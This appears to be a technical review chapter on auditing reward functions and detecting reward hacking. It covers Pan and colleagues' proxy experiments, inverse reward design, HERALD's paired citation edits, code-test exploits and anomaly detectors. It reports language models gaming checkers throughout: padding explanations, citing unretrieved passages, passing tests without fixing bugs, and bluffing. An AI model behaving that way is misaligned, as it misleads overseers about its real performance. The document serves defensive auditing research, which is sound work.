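Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of capability, each in one environment. In the Atari game, longer training raised both the proxy and the true reward at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. In traffic, they rounded the car's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy roughly constant. In the epidemic simulation, a higher rate of random testing gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy. Monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the problem in the traffic and epidemic tests.

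### The four proxies that did no harm

The four cases without harm are equally important for an auditor, because they show that a faulty formula does not necessarily lead to a bad outcome. One Atari proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. Larger models flew more skilfully and shot less, but they survived much longer and scored points for passing checkpoints. Someone comparing the two formulas might well have expected the score to fall. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, which earned a high proxy reward without flying.

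The other three harmless proxies underweighted acceleration, health or smooth movement, but still included it. A penalty that is too small can still correctly rank the policies that training is likely to find. In the insulin example, a penalty of 25 did so even though the clinicians wanted 40.

However, these results are harmless only in that true reward did not fall as models grew. The Atari proxy in the test of longer training also gave smooth movement too little weight and appears to be the one in the table, yet true reward fell with more training. Pan and colleagues later labelled policies from five of the proxies to test anomaly detectors, including two traffic proxies with wrong weights, one of which is presumably the acceleration proxy. One author judged 7 of 10 policies problematic for one of these two and 9 of 12 for the other.

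### Why a correlation check would have passed

One way to check a proxy is to measure its correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues did this for policies from early in training and for those that scored highest on the proxy, using 30 trajectories from each. The correlation was lower for the highest-scoring policies but usually still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen with model size. The exception was the merging road with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. That case also showed the most reward hacking, while the most highly correlated pairs of proxy and true reward showed none, so the check has some value.

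The correlation between proxy and true reward across one policy's trajectories does not show how the two rewards will change when training replaces that policy with another. Suppose three trajectories from a small model score 10, 12 and 14 on both rewards, while three from a large model score 15, 17 and 19 on the proxy but 5, 7 and 9 on the true reward. The correlation is perfect within each model, yet switching from the small model to the large one raises the mean proxy reward by 5 and lowers the mean true reward by 5.

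### When the environment changes

A reward can also fail when the environment contains something the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot whose reward was written for crossing grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the reward does not penalise, and drives into it.

Like the later method of Ratner and colleagues, theirs treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals, such as the number of grass cells crossed, when the robot follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability of the candidate is then

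$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's prior probability, and $\beta$ is again the designer's reliability. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. A candidate therefore gains support only if the chosen proxy scores well under that candidate compared with the alternative proxies.

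Suppose the robot can reach its target in 8 steps, 4 of them on grass, or in 12 steps on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1, and the engineer writes a reward function that makes the robot take the longer route. If the true reward includes a further penalty of 2 for each grass cell, the direct route is worth −16 and the detour −12. If grass is harmless, they are worth −8 and −12. With $\beta = 1$ and only two proxy rewards to choose from, one for each route, the engineer would choose the one for the detour with a probability of 98 per cent if grass is penalised and 2 per cent if it is harmless. If both cases are equally likely at the start, the inferred probability that grass is penalised is 98 per cent.

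The same calculation gives no information about lava. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so every candidate weight for it fits the written reward equally well, and the zero in the code is not evidence that lava is harmless.

The robot must also plan cautiously. If a lava cell could be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward would drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample many candidate reward weights and have the robot plan for the worst of them at each step.

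"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps with 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass in training, and 5 per cent lava in testing. In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. The hardest versions had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each cell. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first assigned every cell to a known terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

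A drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes a good approximation of the true one, and the experiment used simulated designers instead of people. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the central assumption that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, fewer than half of the practitioners' rewards met this assumption when the food and water were in opposite corners.

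An auditor can use this reasoning without the algorithm by listing the features that were absent or hardly varied in the environments where the designers tested the reward. Those tests give little evidence about whether the weights on these features are right, including any weights of zero.

### Model size in later experiments

More recent experiments mostly involve language models, often trained with programmed checkers, and confirm that a proxy can rise while the true reward falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), for example, reports this for a language model trained with a fixed, imperfect checker. The evidence on model size is less consistent, although Wang and colleagues set out in their survey to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter.

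*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) partly supports the idea of phase transitions. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, in models that also showed signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept. By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in models that process images and text, the hacking rate under one reward fell from 42.6 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent at 32 billion. An improved reward lowered the largest model's rate to 11.9 per cent. *SpecBench* (2026) compared finished coding agents instead of training runs. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests, but stronger agents did better on the hidden ones, and even the strongest had a gap between its visible and hidden test results.

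A more capable model may be better at both exploiting a reward and doing the task, so the outcome can depend on which of these pays more. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with models that judge whether a Python function has a bug. An answer of "buggy" earns $r$ if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. An answer of "correct" always earns $b$, because tests cannot prove that a program is right. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns $pr$ on average, so it pays more than a bluff when

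$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For a coding model with $p = 0.735$, a working counterexample has to earn more than 1.36 times as much as a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before training and tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic problems and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Extra training raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77 for one model on the logic problems. All three of its runs then stayed honest at a payoff where none of three earlier runs had. But raising the payoff too far also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

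In this task, a more capable model has less incentive to bluff because successful honest work can earn more reward. Greater skill does not help this way on the merging road, because even a smooth merge gives a lower average traffic speed than stopping the car. An auditor can tell these situations apart by comparing the reward for a known exploit with the reward for doing the task perfectly. If the exploit earns more, greater capability does not make the system safer.

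Experiments on task difficulty fit this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games and found that most hacked more often as the tasks became harder. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), easier tasks stopped one model from returning to hacking, but another model, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it. Limiting how many correct answers counted towards each update made both models return to hacking sooner.

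### Training length and the mix of tasks

A short trial run can miss reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the score from a language model acting as judge, plus a bonus for a known irrelevant feature, such as praise for its own answer. They tested four such bonuses on each of two sets of tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478, so a 60-step trial would have shown no hacking in any of them.

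The tasks also determined which bonuses the model exploited. It exploited a bonus for phrases of blessing only on medical questions, starting at step 68, and a bonus for a particular format only on general instructions, starting at step 301. Within each set of tasks, the model exploited features sooner if they had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. This difference in frequency might serve as an early warning, but the evidence comes from only six runs on one model.

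Short trials can also give false alarms. Bottman and Oblomkov found that runs with a ratio just above 1 first became less honest, and almost completely dishonest on code, before recovering. Even the expected reward at the start of training does not reliably predict the outcome. When they replaced the checker with random rewards that had the same initial average, runs with a ratio just below 1 always ended in bluffing, whereas some runs with the checker stayed honest. The checker gave higher rewards as the model's counterexamples improved, but the random rewards did not increase.

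### What a small audit can predict

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an audit before training predicts what happens during training. The models had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly how well an explanation identified the features behind the decision, so the true reward was known. Before training, the team had several faulty checkers score prepared explanations. The team recorded how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were generally too high or too low.

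One checker tested only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. It scored the worse explanation higher in 21 per cent of pairs, and its scores were too high because an explanation that names every feature always passes. During training, models padded their explanations with irrelevant features. In one run, the checker's score reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A checker that lacked one of the policy's rules often gave the wrong score but rarely ranked explanations in the wrong order, and training with it did no measurable harm.

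When the team repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, they found a smaller effect in the same direction. Training with the padding-prone checker gave a lower true reward than training with the exact one in all ten repeat runs, and the difference was clear in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and nothing the team tested explained why it was smaller. One model lost only 0.02 at first, but 0.09 when it started training with more skill at the task. As in the work by Pan and colleagues, the fault in the reward was harder to detect with the weaker system.

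*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased when the same checker error produced reward on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which suggests that a shared model applies what it learns on one prompt to others. An auditor should therefore check whether a misranked answer to one task would also score well on the other tasks.

Predicting when reward hacking will become common requires data from training runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems with two known loopholes and found that how often a model hacked at the start did not determine how soon it would hack in half of its attempts. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would reach that point under eight training plans. Repeated runs of the same plan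 reached it at different times. The simulator's predictions of the median time were off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates based on five real runs of each plan. The predictions also helped them choose a task order that delayed hacking.

The simulator helps compare training plans, but it cannot find new loopholes because it needs a detector that already recognises the hacks and training runs on the same set of problems. If small traffic models had never stopped on the ramp, a simulator like this one would have had no examples for predicting that larger models would stop there.

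## Tests run before training

An auditor can also test the reward function before training by running it on recorded behaviour and checking whether better behaviour scores higher.

### Paired tests

A paired test checks whether a reward function gives worse behaviour a lower return. The auditor takes a recorded trajectory, changes one thing that makes the behaviour worse, and computes the return for both versions. If the return does not fall, the reward function has a fault. Unlike most code tests, a paired test does not require a known correct output. Nobody knows the correct return for a day of insulin treatment, but a clinician can often say which of two days was worse.

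The insulin reward from the first section gives +1 for a reading in range and −10 for a low one. If an auditor lowers one reading in a recorded day from 75 to 65 mg/dL, the return falls by 11, as it should. If the auditor lowers a reading from 65 to 45, which is much more dangerous, the return should also fall, but it stays the same because the formula ignores how low a reading is.

A paired test changes only one thing in a log, which makes it easier to find the reward term responsible for a failure. The parked-or-crash comparisons of driving rewards, by contrast, involve two entirely different drives. A paired test also needs only a log, while the scripted exploit policies in the BIRD study needed a simulator. However, a real policy might never produce the edited log, so a failed test proves that the reward prefers something bad, but not that training will produce it.

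### HERALD's reward and its three edits

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, ran paired tests on a hand-weighted reward for search agents. These are language models that look up passages in a fixed collection, answer a question and cite passages by number. The reward is

$$R_0 = (1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c) - (0.80v + 0.55h + 0.04t + 0.004\ell)$$

Here $a$ is the quality of the answer, $g$ is how well the evidence supports it, $c$ is compliance with output rules, $t$ is the resources used in searching, $v$ is the number of invalid actions and $\ell$ is length. The term $h$ is the average of seven yes-or-no flags for suspicious behaviour, one of which marks a citation to a passage the agent never retrieved.

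Citing an unretrieved passage reduces the reward by about 0.079, rather than the full 0.55, because a single flag raises $h$ by only one seventh. A rise of 0.075 in the support score $g$ is enough to offset this reduction.

Liu and colleagues made three exact edits to recorded runs and defined three checks that the edits should trigger:

| Edit | What changes | Check it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
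| Deleted search | All searches and results disappear, while the answer and citations stay | $U$: an answer without a search, and $L$ |
| Laundered citation | A real passage that the agent never retrieved replaces a cited one | $L$: a citation to a real but unretrieved passage |
| Invented citation | A number that is not in the collection replaces a cited one | $F$: a citation to a passage that does not exist |

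An edit is eligible only if it switches on every check it targets, and the main results include only edits that also leave the other checks unchanged. The first requirement excludes runs that had already broken the rule. Editing such a run adds no new violation, so a low score for the edit is weak evidence about the reward.

The margin is the reward after the edit minus the reward before it:

$$M = R(\text{edited run}) - R(\text{original run})$$

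If $M$ is zero or more, the edit succeeds and the reward fails the test. A tie ($M = 0$) counts as a failure because a reward that scores honest and dishonest runs equally gives the agent no incentive to be honest.

For laundered citations, a program with no access to the benchmark's correct answers proposes up to eight replacement passages that share words with the question and the agent's answer. Liu and colleagues report how often the program's first choice succeeds and how often the worst case, the passage that earns the most reward, succeeds.

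### One strengthened check

The main data were 800 recorded runs of one model, Qwen3-8B, on three question-answering benchmarks. Some questions appeared twice, so Liu and colleagues grouped the runs by question, which left 593 clusters eligible for all three edits.

The base reward passed two of the three tests, scoring every run with deleted searches or an invented citation below the original. Deleting the searches avoided the search penalty but set off flags that lowered the score by more. Two simpler rewards did much worse. A reward for the answer alone failed on every edit because the edits leave the answer intact. A reward that also subtracted a search penalty scored runs higher when their searches were deleted.

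The base reward failed on some laundered citations. The edited run scored at least as well as the original on 4.30 per cent of questions with the program's first choice, and on 6.66 per cent (about 40 of the 593 questions) in the worst case. The average worst-case margin was −0.489, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed these failures.

Liu and colleagues then added a separate penalty for each check and tried all eight combinations. The success rate of laundering stayed at 6.66 per cent in every combination without the penalty for $L$ and fell to zero in every combination with it. The base reward already handled the other two faults, so only the penalty for $L$ was needed.

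The penalty also had to be large enough. Laundering edits succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time with a penalty of 0.3, 3.2 per cent with 0.6, and never with 1.2, the value fixed for the audit. In the recorded runs, the largest gain from any laundering edit under the base reward was about 0.814, so any penalty above that would have stopped every edit tested. This threshold does not appear in the formula.

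The fault also appeared in another set of recorded runs, from four models, where the worst-case rate under the base reward ranged from 10.57 to 19.60 per cent. The strengthened check again reduced the rate to zero.

### What zero failures in 593 questions can show

Zero observed failures do not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the reward fails on a proportion $p$ of questions, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

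$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/593} \approx 0.005$$

If the reward failed on 0.5 per cent of all such questions, a sample of 593 would contain no failures only about one time in twenty. Higher rates would make a clean result less likely, so 0.5 per cent is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. For a large sample of $n$ questions with no failures, the limit is close to $3/n$. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 independent questions without a failure. The grouping matters because repeating a question does not add an independent one.

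The limit applies only to questions and edits like those in the test. When a different program proposed the replacement passages, the base reward's worst-case rate rose from 4.38 per cent with one candidate to 13.74 per cent with sixteen.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a similar dependence in programming tasks where the reward is a set of tests. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. It succeeded on 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks, and a stronger model succeeded on an average of 57.8 per cent, so the failure rate depends on both the reward and the attacker.

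Auditors must also confirm that the supposedly worse behaviour is worse. In Rajan's audit, when the stronger model could not see the correct fix, 31 per cent of the passing patches it offered as exploits were the correct fix. A strengthened reward can also wrongly reject good behaviour. Of the new tests that a language model wrote to block exploits, 61.9 per cent also rejected the correct fix. An auditor who strengthens a reward should therefore run it on good trajectories as well as bad ones.

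### How a new penalty can cancel an old one

Adding more penalties made the search agent's reward weaker. Liu and colleagues tested the strengthened check together with several other penalties. With this combination, laundering succeeded on 3.37 per cent of questions in the worst case, compared with none for the strengthened check alone. The combination also penalised about a quarter of the runs that followed the basic rules for searching and citing.

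Citing an unretrieved passage could still raise the total reward despite the strengthened check, because the reward also included a 0.8 penalty for citing passages that the benchmark's annotators had not marked as evidence. In one recorded run, the original answer had incurred this penalty. Replacing its citation with an unretrieved passage raised the base reward by 0.814, and the strengthened check subtracted 1.2. Those two changes alone would have left the edited run 0.386 below the original. But the new citation also avoided the 0.8 penalty, so the edited run scored 0.414 higher.

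In general, let $d_j$ be 1 if an edit switches penalty $j$ on, −1 if it switches the penalty off and 0 if it does neither. If $\lambda_j$ is the size of the penalty, then

$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} - \sum_j \lambda_j d_j$$

where the sum covers the added penalties. They can be relied on to lower the margin, or leave it unchanged, only if no edit switches any of them off.

Adding a penalty to a driving reward could make an unsafe drive score higher than a safe one. Suppose a car brakes hard to avoid a collision, which carries a 10-point penalty. In an edited copy of the drive, the car does not brake, gains 3 points for saving time and has the collision, so it scores 7 points lower. The engineers then add an 8-point penalty for hard braking to make the ride more comfortable. The edited drive avoids that penalty and now scores 1 point higher than the safe one. Each penalty looks sensible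 by itself, so the auditor has to rerun every paired test after each change to the reward.

Average margins can also hide this problem. For laundered citations, the attacker's average margin was worse with the larger bundle (−2.132) than with the strengthened check alone (−1.689), even though more of the edits succeeded with the larger bundle.

### From a repaired reward to a trained agent

Repairing the reward had little demonstrable effect on training. Liu and colleagues trained one agent with the base reward and another with the strengthened check, using the same starting model, questions and amount of training. They then tested both agents on 256 new questions from each of the three benchmarks.

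They had decided beforehand that the repair must not reduce accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, and required the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss to stay below that limit. The repaired reward met this requirement on two benchmarks and failed it on the third, MuSiQue. The estimated loss there was only 0.78 points, but the interval extended to 3.52, so the test could not rule out a loss above the limit.

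Strengthening the check did not reduce the violation it targets, which is citing a real passage that the agent had not retrieved. The agent trained on the base reward never did this in 3,840 test runs, and the agent trained with the strengthened check did it seven times. Seven cases are too few to establish an increase, but they are not evidence of improvement.

During training, only 18 of 58,368 runs triggered the check, so the agent had few examples to learn from. The training algorithm weakened the signal further because it compares each attempt's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same question. If one attempt in eight incurs the 1.2 penalty, its reward relative to the average falls by 1.05 and the others' rises by 0.15. If all eight incur it, the average also falls by 1.2, so the penalty has no effect on their relative rewards. The penalty appeared in seven groups of attempts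 and cancelled out in two of them.

The agent trained with the repair cited evidence slightly better. Across the three benchmarks, its citation precision was 2.02 points higher and its rate of unsupported citations was 1.69 points lower. However, each reward had only one training run, and the penalty changed the training signal in just five groups, so ordinary variation between runs could explain gains of this size.

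*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a similar gap between an audit's findings and the effects of training. Before training, the audit sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But after 400 training steps, models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than models trained on the larger set, with an upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap. The models were small and the runs short, so the result does not rule out greater harm from longer training or larger models.

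### Predicting which faults will grow

If a search agent almost never launders citations before training, training has little of that behavior to reinforce. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check that accounts for what the initial policy already does. They tested it on visual reward models, neural networks that score a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction.

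The auditor runs the initial policy, labels each run as a success, the failure being tested for, or some other failure, and scores every run with the reward function. If runs with the tested failure score higher on average than the other runs, the auditor predicts that training will make that failure more common.

The rule comes from a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each trajectory $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

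$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When optimisation is weak (large $\beta$), the share of runs with outcome $c$ grows if their mean reward is above the mean for all runs, and shrinks if it is below.

In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but in 14 per cent of the initial policy's runs it opened the upper drawer further than the middle one. The reward model gave those runs a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all runs, so the rule predicted that both outcomes would become more common. After training with the reward model, wrong-drawer runs rose to 25 per cent and successes rose from 17 to 27 per cent. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised the success rate without a clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

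Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. It correctly predicted growth in five and no growth in four. They made seven of these predictions before training. The studies covered only two tasks between them, opening a drawer and stacking a cube, so they are not nine independent trials.

The auditor also has to choose which outcomes to compare a failure with. Luo and colleagues compared opening the wrong drawer with all runs, because it can replace any other outcome. In the stacking task, they compared stacking the wrong cube only with stacking the right one, because the initial policy chose a cube by its position and so the first outcome mainly replaced the second. A failure that scores above the average run but below a success would count as a warning in the comparison with all runs, but not in the comparison with successes.

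The check is exact only for weak optimisation. Suppose 20 per cent of an initial policy's runs succeed and score 0.6, 70 per cent achieve little and score 0.2, and 10 per cent attempt an exploit. The exploit usually scores 0.1, but one attempt in ten scores 1.0. Its mean is 0.19, below the overall mean of about 0.28, so the check raises no warning. The formula lowers the exploit's share from 10 to 9.4 per cent when $1/\beta = 1$, but raises it to 72 per cent when $1/\beta = 10$, because it then gives the rare high scores much more weight. An auditor who expects heavy optimisation should inspect the highest-scoring runs as well as the averages.

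The check also cannot assess a failure that the initial policy never produces, such as stopping on the ramp, which the small traffic models never did.

The rule uses only outcomes and scores, so an auditor can apply it to a hand-written reward, although the nine studies did not test faulty hand-written formulas. Suppose half of an insulin controller's days match policy A's in the first section, with no lows and a return of 200, and half match policy B's, with three lows and a return of 230. The days with lows score above the average of 215, so the rule predicts that training will make them more common. This prediction is valid only if the controller could have turned one kind of day into the other. If the days with lows score better because the patient ate less, the auditor should compare days with similar meals.

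The repair that Luo and colleagues tested may also work for hand-written rewards. After each run, they returned the objects that the instruction did not name to their starting positions, rendered the images again and scored those images. This stopped the wrong-object failures from growing. The equivalent here would be to reset the variables that should not matter and recompute the score, which requires someone to know which variables those are.

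### Ranking successes above failures

Systems that use language models to write rewards sometimes screen out bad candidates before training on them. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a candidate passes if every successful trajectory has a higher average reward per step than every failed one:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{G(\tau)}{|\tau|} \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{G(\tau)}{|\tau|}$$

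Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps. In practice, Sun and colleagues relaxed this to a threshold of 80 per cent. The system trains a policy on a candidate that passes and returns a failing one to the language model with examples. The first candidate is not screened, because the system needs a training run to collect trajectories. On 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks, the final rewards roughly matched or outperformed expert-written ones.

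Dividing each trajectory's return by its length keeps long failures from outscoring successes merely because they last longer, but training maximises the total return. Suppose a robot can finish in 50 steps at 1 point each, or hover near the target for 200 steps at half a point each. Finishing has the higher average, so the reward function passes the screen. But with a discount factor of 0.99, hovering has a return of about 43.3 and finishing about 39.5, so training favours hovering. An auditor should repeat the comparison with undivided returns.

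*PROF* (2025) avoids the initial training run. It ranks candidate rewards by how often expert trajectories outscore both recorded trajectories of unknown quality and copies with added noise. However, noise tends to produce clumsy behaviour, and a reward that penalises clumsiness can still favour a skilful exploit.

The drawer study shows how a screening test can pass a faulty reward. The reward model ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85 per cent of the time, but most failures were runs that achieved little and were easy to rank. It ranked successes above runs that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A screening test should therefore report a separate result for each kind of failure.

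A short test can be enough if it compares the right pairs of trajectories. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For these rewards, each preference for one trajectory over another sets a condition on the weights. In the insulin example, preferring policy A to policy B requires a low-reading penalty above 20. In one small grid world, two comparisons were enough to prove that any robot satisfying both would behave optimally there. An auditor who can read the weights of a written reward can check such conditions by arithmetic, without running the robot.

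The proof assumes that the true reward uses the same features as the reward being tested, so the test cannot reveal a missing feature. Testing is also harder when people's preferences replace a known reward. In a driving simulator, a six-question test classified rewards perfectly when a program supplied the preferences. A pilot study with real people produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate.

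### Comparing the tests

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired edits (Liu and colleagues) | Reward code, logs and edits known to be worse | Faults that no edit targets, and whether training will find a fault | 800 recorded runs in the main audit, with no training |
| Search for exploits (Rajan) | An attacker and a correct solution to compare with | Exploits beyond the attacker's skill | $14.36 in model fees for 49 tasks, plus computing time |
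| Outcome averages (Luo and colleagues) | Labelled runs of the initial policy | New behaviour, and rare high scores under strong optimisation | 120 to 512 runs, against 5,040 for one training run |
| Success ranking (Sun and colleagues) | Successful and failed trajectories | Uncommon failures, and errors hidden by dividing by length | One training run before the first screen |
| Preference test (Brown and colleagues) | Shared features and reliable preferences | Features that the reward leaves out | Six questions, chosen from 100 answered comparisons |

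The evidence for these tests comes mostly from language agents and simulated robots. Luo and colleagues also ran their trained policies on a real robot arm, where policies trained with the faulty reward went to the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those trained with the completion reward. None of the studies covers a certified safety-critical system, such as an approved insulin pump or a production car.

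Paired edits are the easiest of these tests to apply to safety-critical systems, because an auditor can run them on existing logs without exposing anyone to a new policy. The auditor could draw the edits from the hazard analysis that engineers already prepare, with at least one edit for each hazard. Outcome averages could then help the auditor decide which faults are most urgent, if the initial policy's logs contain enough examples of each. For a hazard missing from the logs, such as a fatal overdose, the auditor would have to simulate the patient or write the trajectory by hand.

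## Tests run during and after training

When a trained policy misbehaves, either the reward function favours the bad behaviour or training failed to find behaviour that scores higher. An auditor can tell which by using the reward function to score both the policy's run and a good reference trajectory, such as a recorded human drive. The fault lies in the reward function if the reference scores lower than the policy's run, and in training if it scores higher.

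### Reward or optimiser?

Take the merging road with ten cars, and suppose that the trained car stops on the ramp. The reference is a drive in which it merges. Here are the scores under two possible training rewards:

| Training reward | Policy stops | Reference merges | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed in metres per second | 27 | 24 | Reward |
| Minus the average commute in seconds | −96 | −50 | Optimiser |

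The car does the same thing in both rows, so watching it would not show whether the reward is at fault. If the reward is average speed, engineers have to rewrite it. If the reward is commute time, they should look at the learning algorithm, the model or the length of training.

The two runs must start from the same conditions. The auditor should use the discount factor from training and the reward the learner received, after any clipping. If outcomes are random, the auditor needs to compare averages over many runs.

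The reward and the optimiser can both be at fault. Suppose a clumsy but safe reference scores 200, the unsafe policy scores 230 and a skilled safe drive would score 260. The reward wrongly ranks the unsafe policy above the safe reference, and training also failed to find the skilled safe drive. If the reference outscores the policy, this particular failure is ruled out, but an exploit that training has not yet found might score higher than the reference. The comparison is also fair only if the policy could have followed the reference. In the traffic simulation, the policy observes only the cars immediately ahead and behind, so a human driver who reacts to something further away is not a fair reference.

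### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

The attribution test begins once someone has noticed bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues proposed a benchmark called Polynomaly for detecting such behaviour when the true reward is unavailable. It uses policies trained on five of their faulty traffic and epidemic proxies, and includes only those that one author had labelled clearly acceptable or clearly problematic based on their true reward. The detector is not given these labels, but it is given a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized model that people have judged acceptable though not the best possible.

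The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution approximates another. Measured in bits, the result ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If one policy brakes with 90 per cent probability and the other with 10 per cent, the result is about 0.53. Pan and colleagues also used the Hellinger distance, a similar measure. They summarised each run by the mean or the range of these differences.

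They scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector reaches 100 per cent.

| Task and type of error | Acceptable policies | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
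|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging road, weights | 3 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging road, scope | 7 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging road, concept | 16 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, weights | 3 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, concept | 7 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. A detector can do worse than chance because it measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how harmful it is. An acceptable policy may drive more smoothly than the trusted policy and differ from it slightly at every step, while a problematic policy matches the trusted one until a single disastrous decision. The mean difference can then make the acceptable policy look more suspicious. The range of differences is more sensitive to a single large one, which may be why it did best on the epidemic task.

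These percentages come from very few policies. The detector that scored 45.2 per cent ordered 19 of 42 pairs correctly, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing, and the 88.9 per cent depends on three acceptable policies. Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score each detector could reach. The F-1 score combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. In five of the 15 results, that best score equals the score for flagging every policy.

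More recent detectors use other evidence, such as training logs or a second, stricter check. The studies below did not use Polynomaly's tasks, so their results cannot be used to measure how much distance-based detection has improved.

### Searching checkpoints for the onset

To repair a training run, engineers also need to know when the bad behaviour began. Wang and colleagues, who trained models with bonuses for irrelevant features such as self-praise, built a language-model agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. Because they had added the bonuses, they could calculate a reference onset, defined as the first step at which the proxy had clearly diverged from the score without the bonus and the rewarded feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most frequent result as the reference onset and reported the earliest and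 latest as an interval.

The agent could read each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total score, and run its own calculations, but it was not told which feature earned the bonus. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. One run, in which the feature spread gradually, accounted for 82 of those steps, though the estimate for that run still fell inside the reference interval. General-purpose coding agents had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged 16 evenly spaced checkpoints one at a time, each missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

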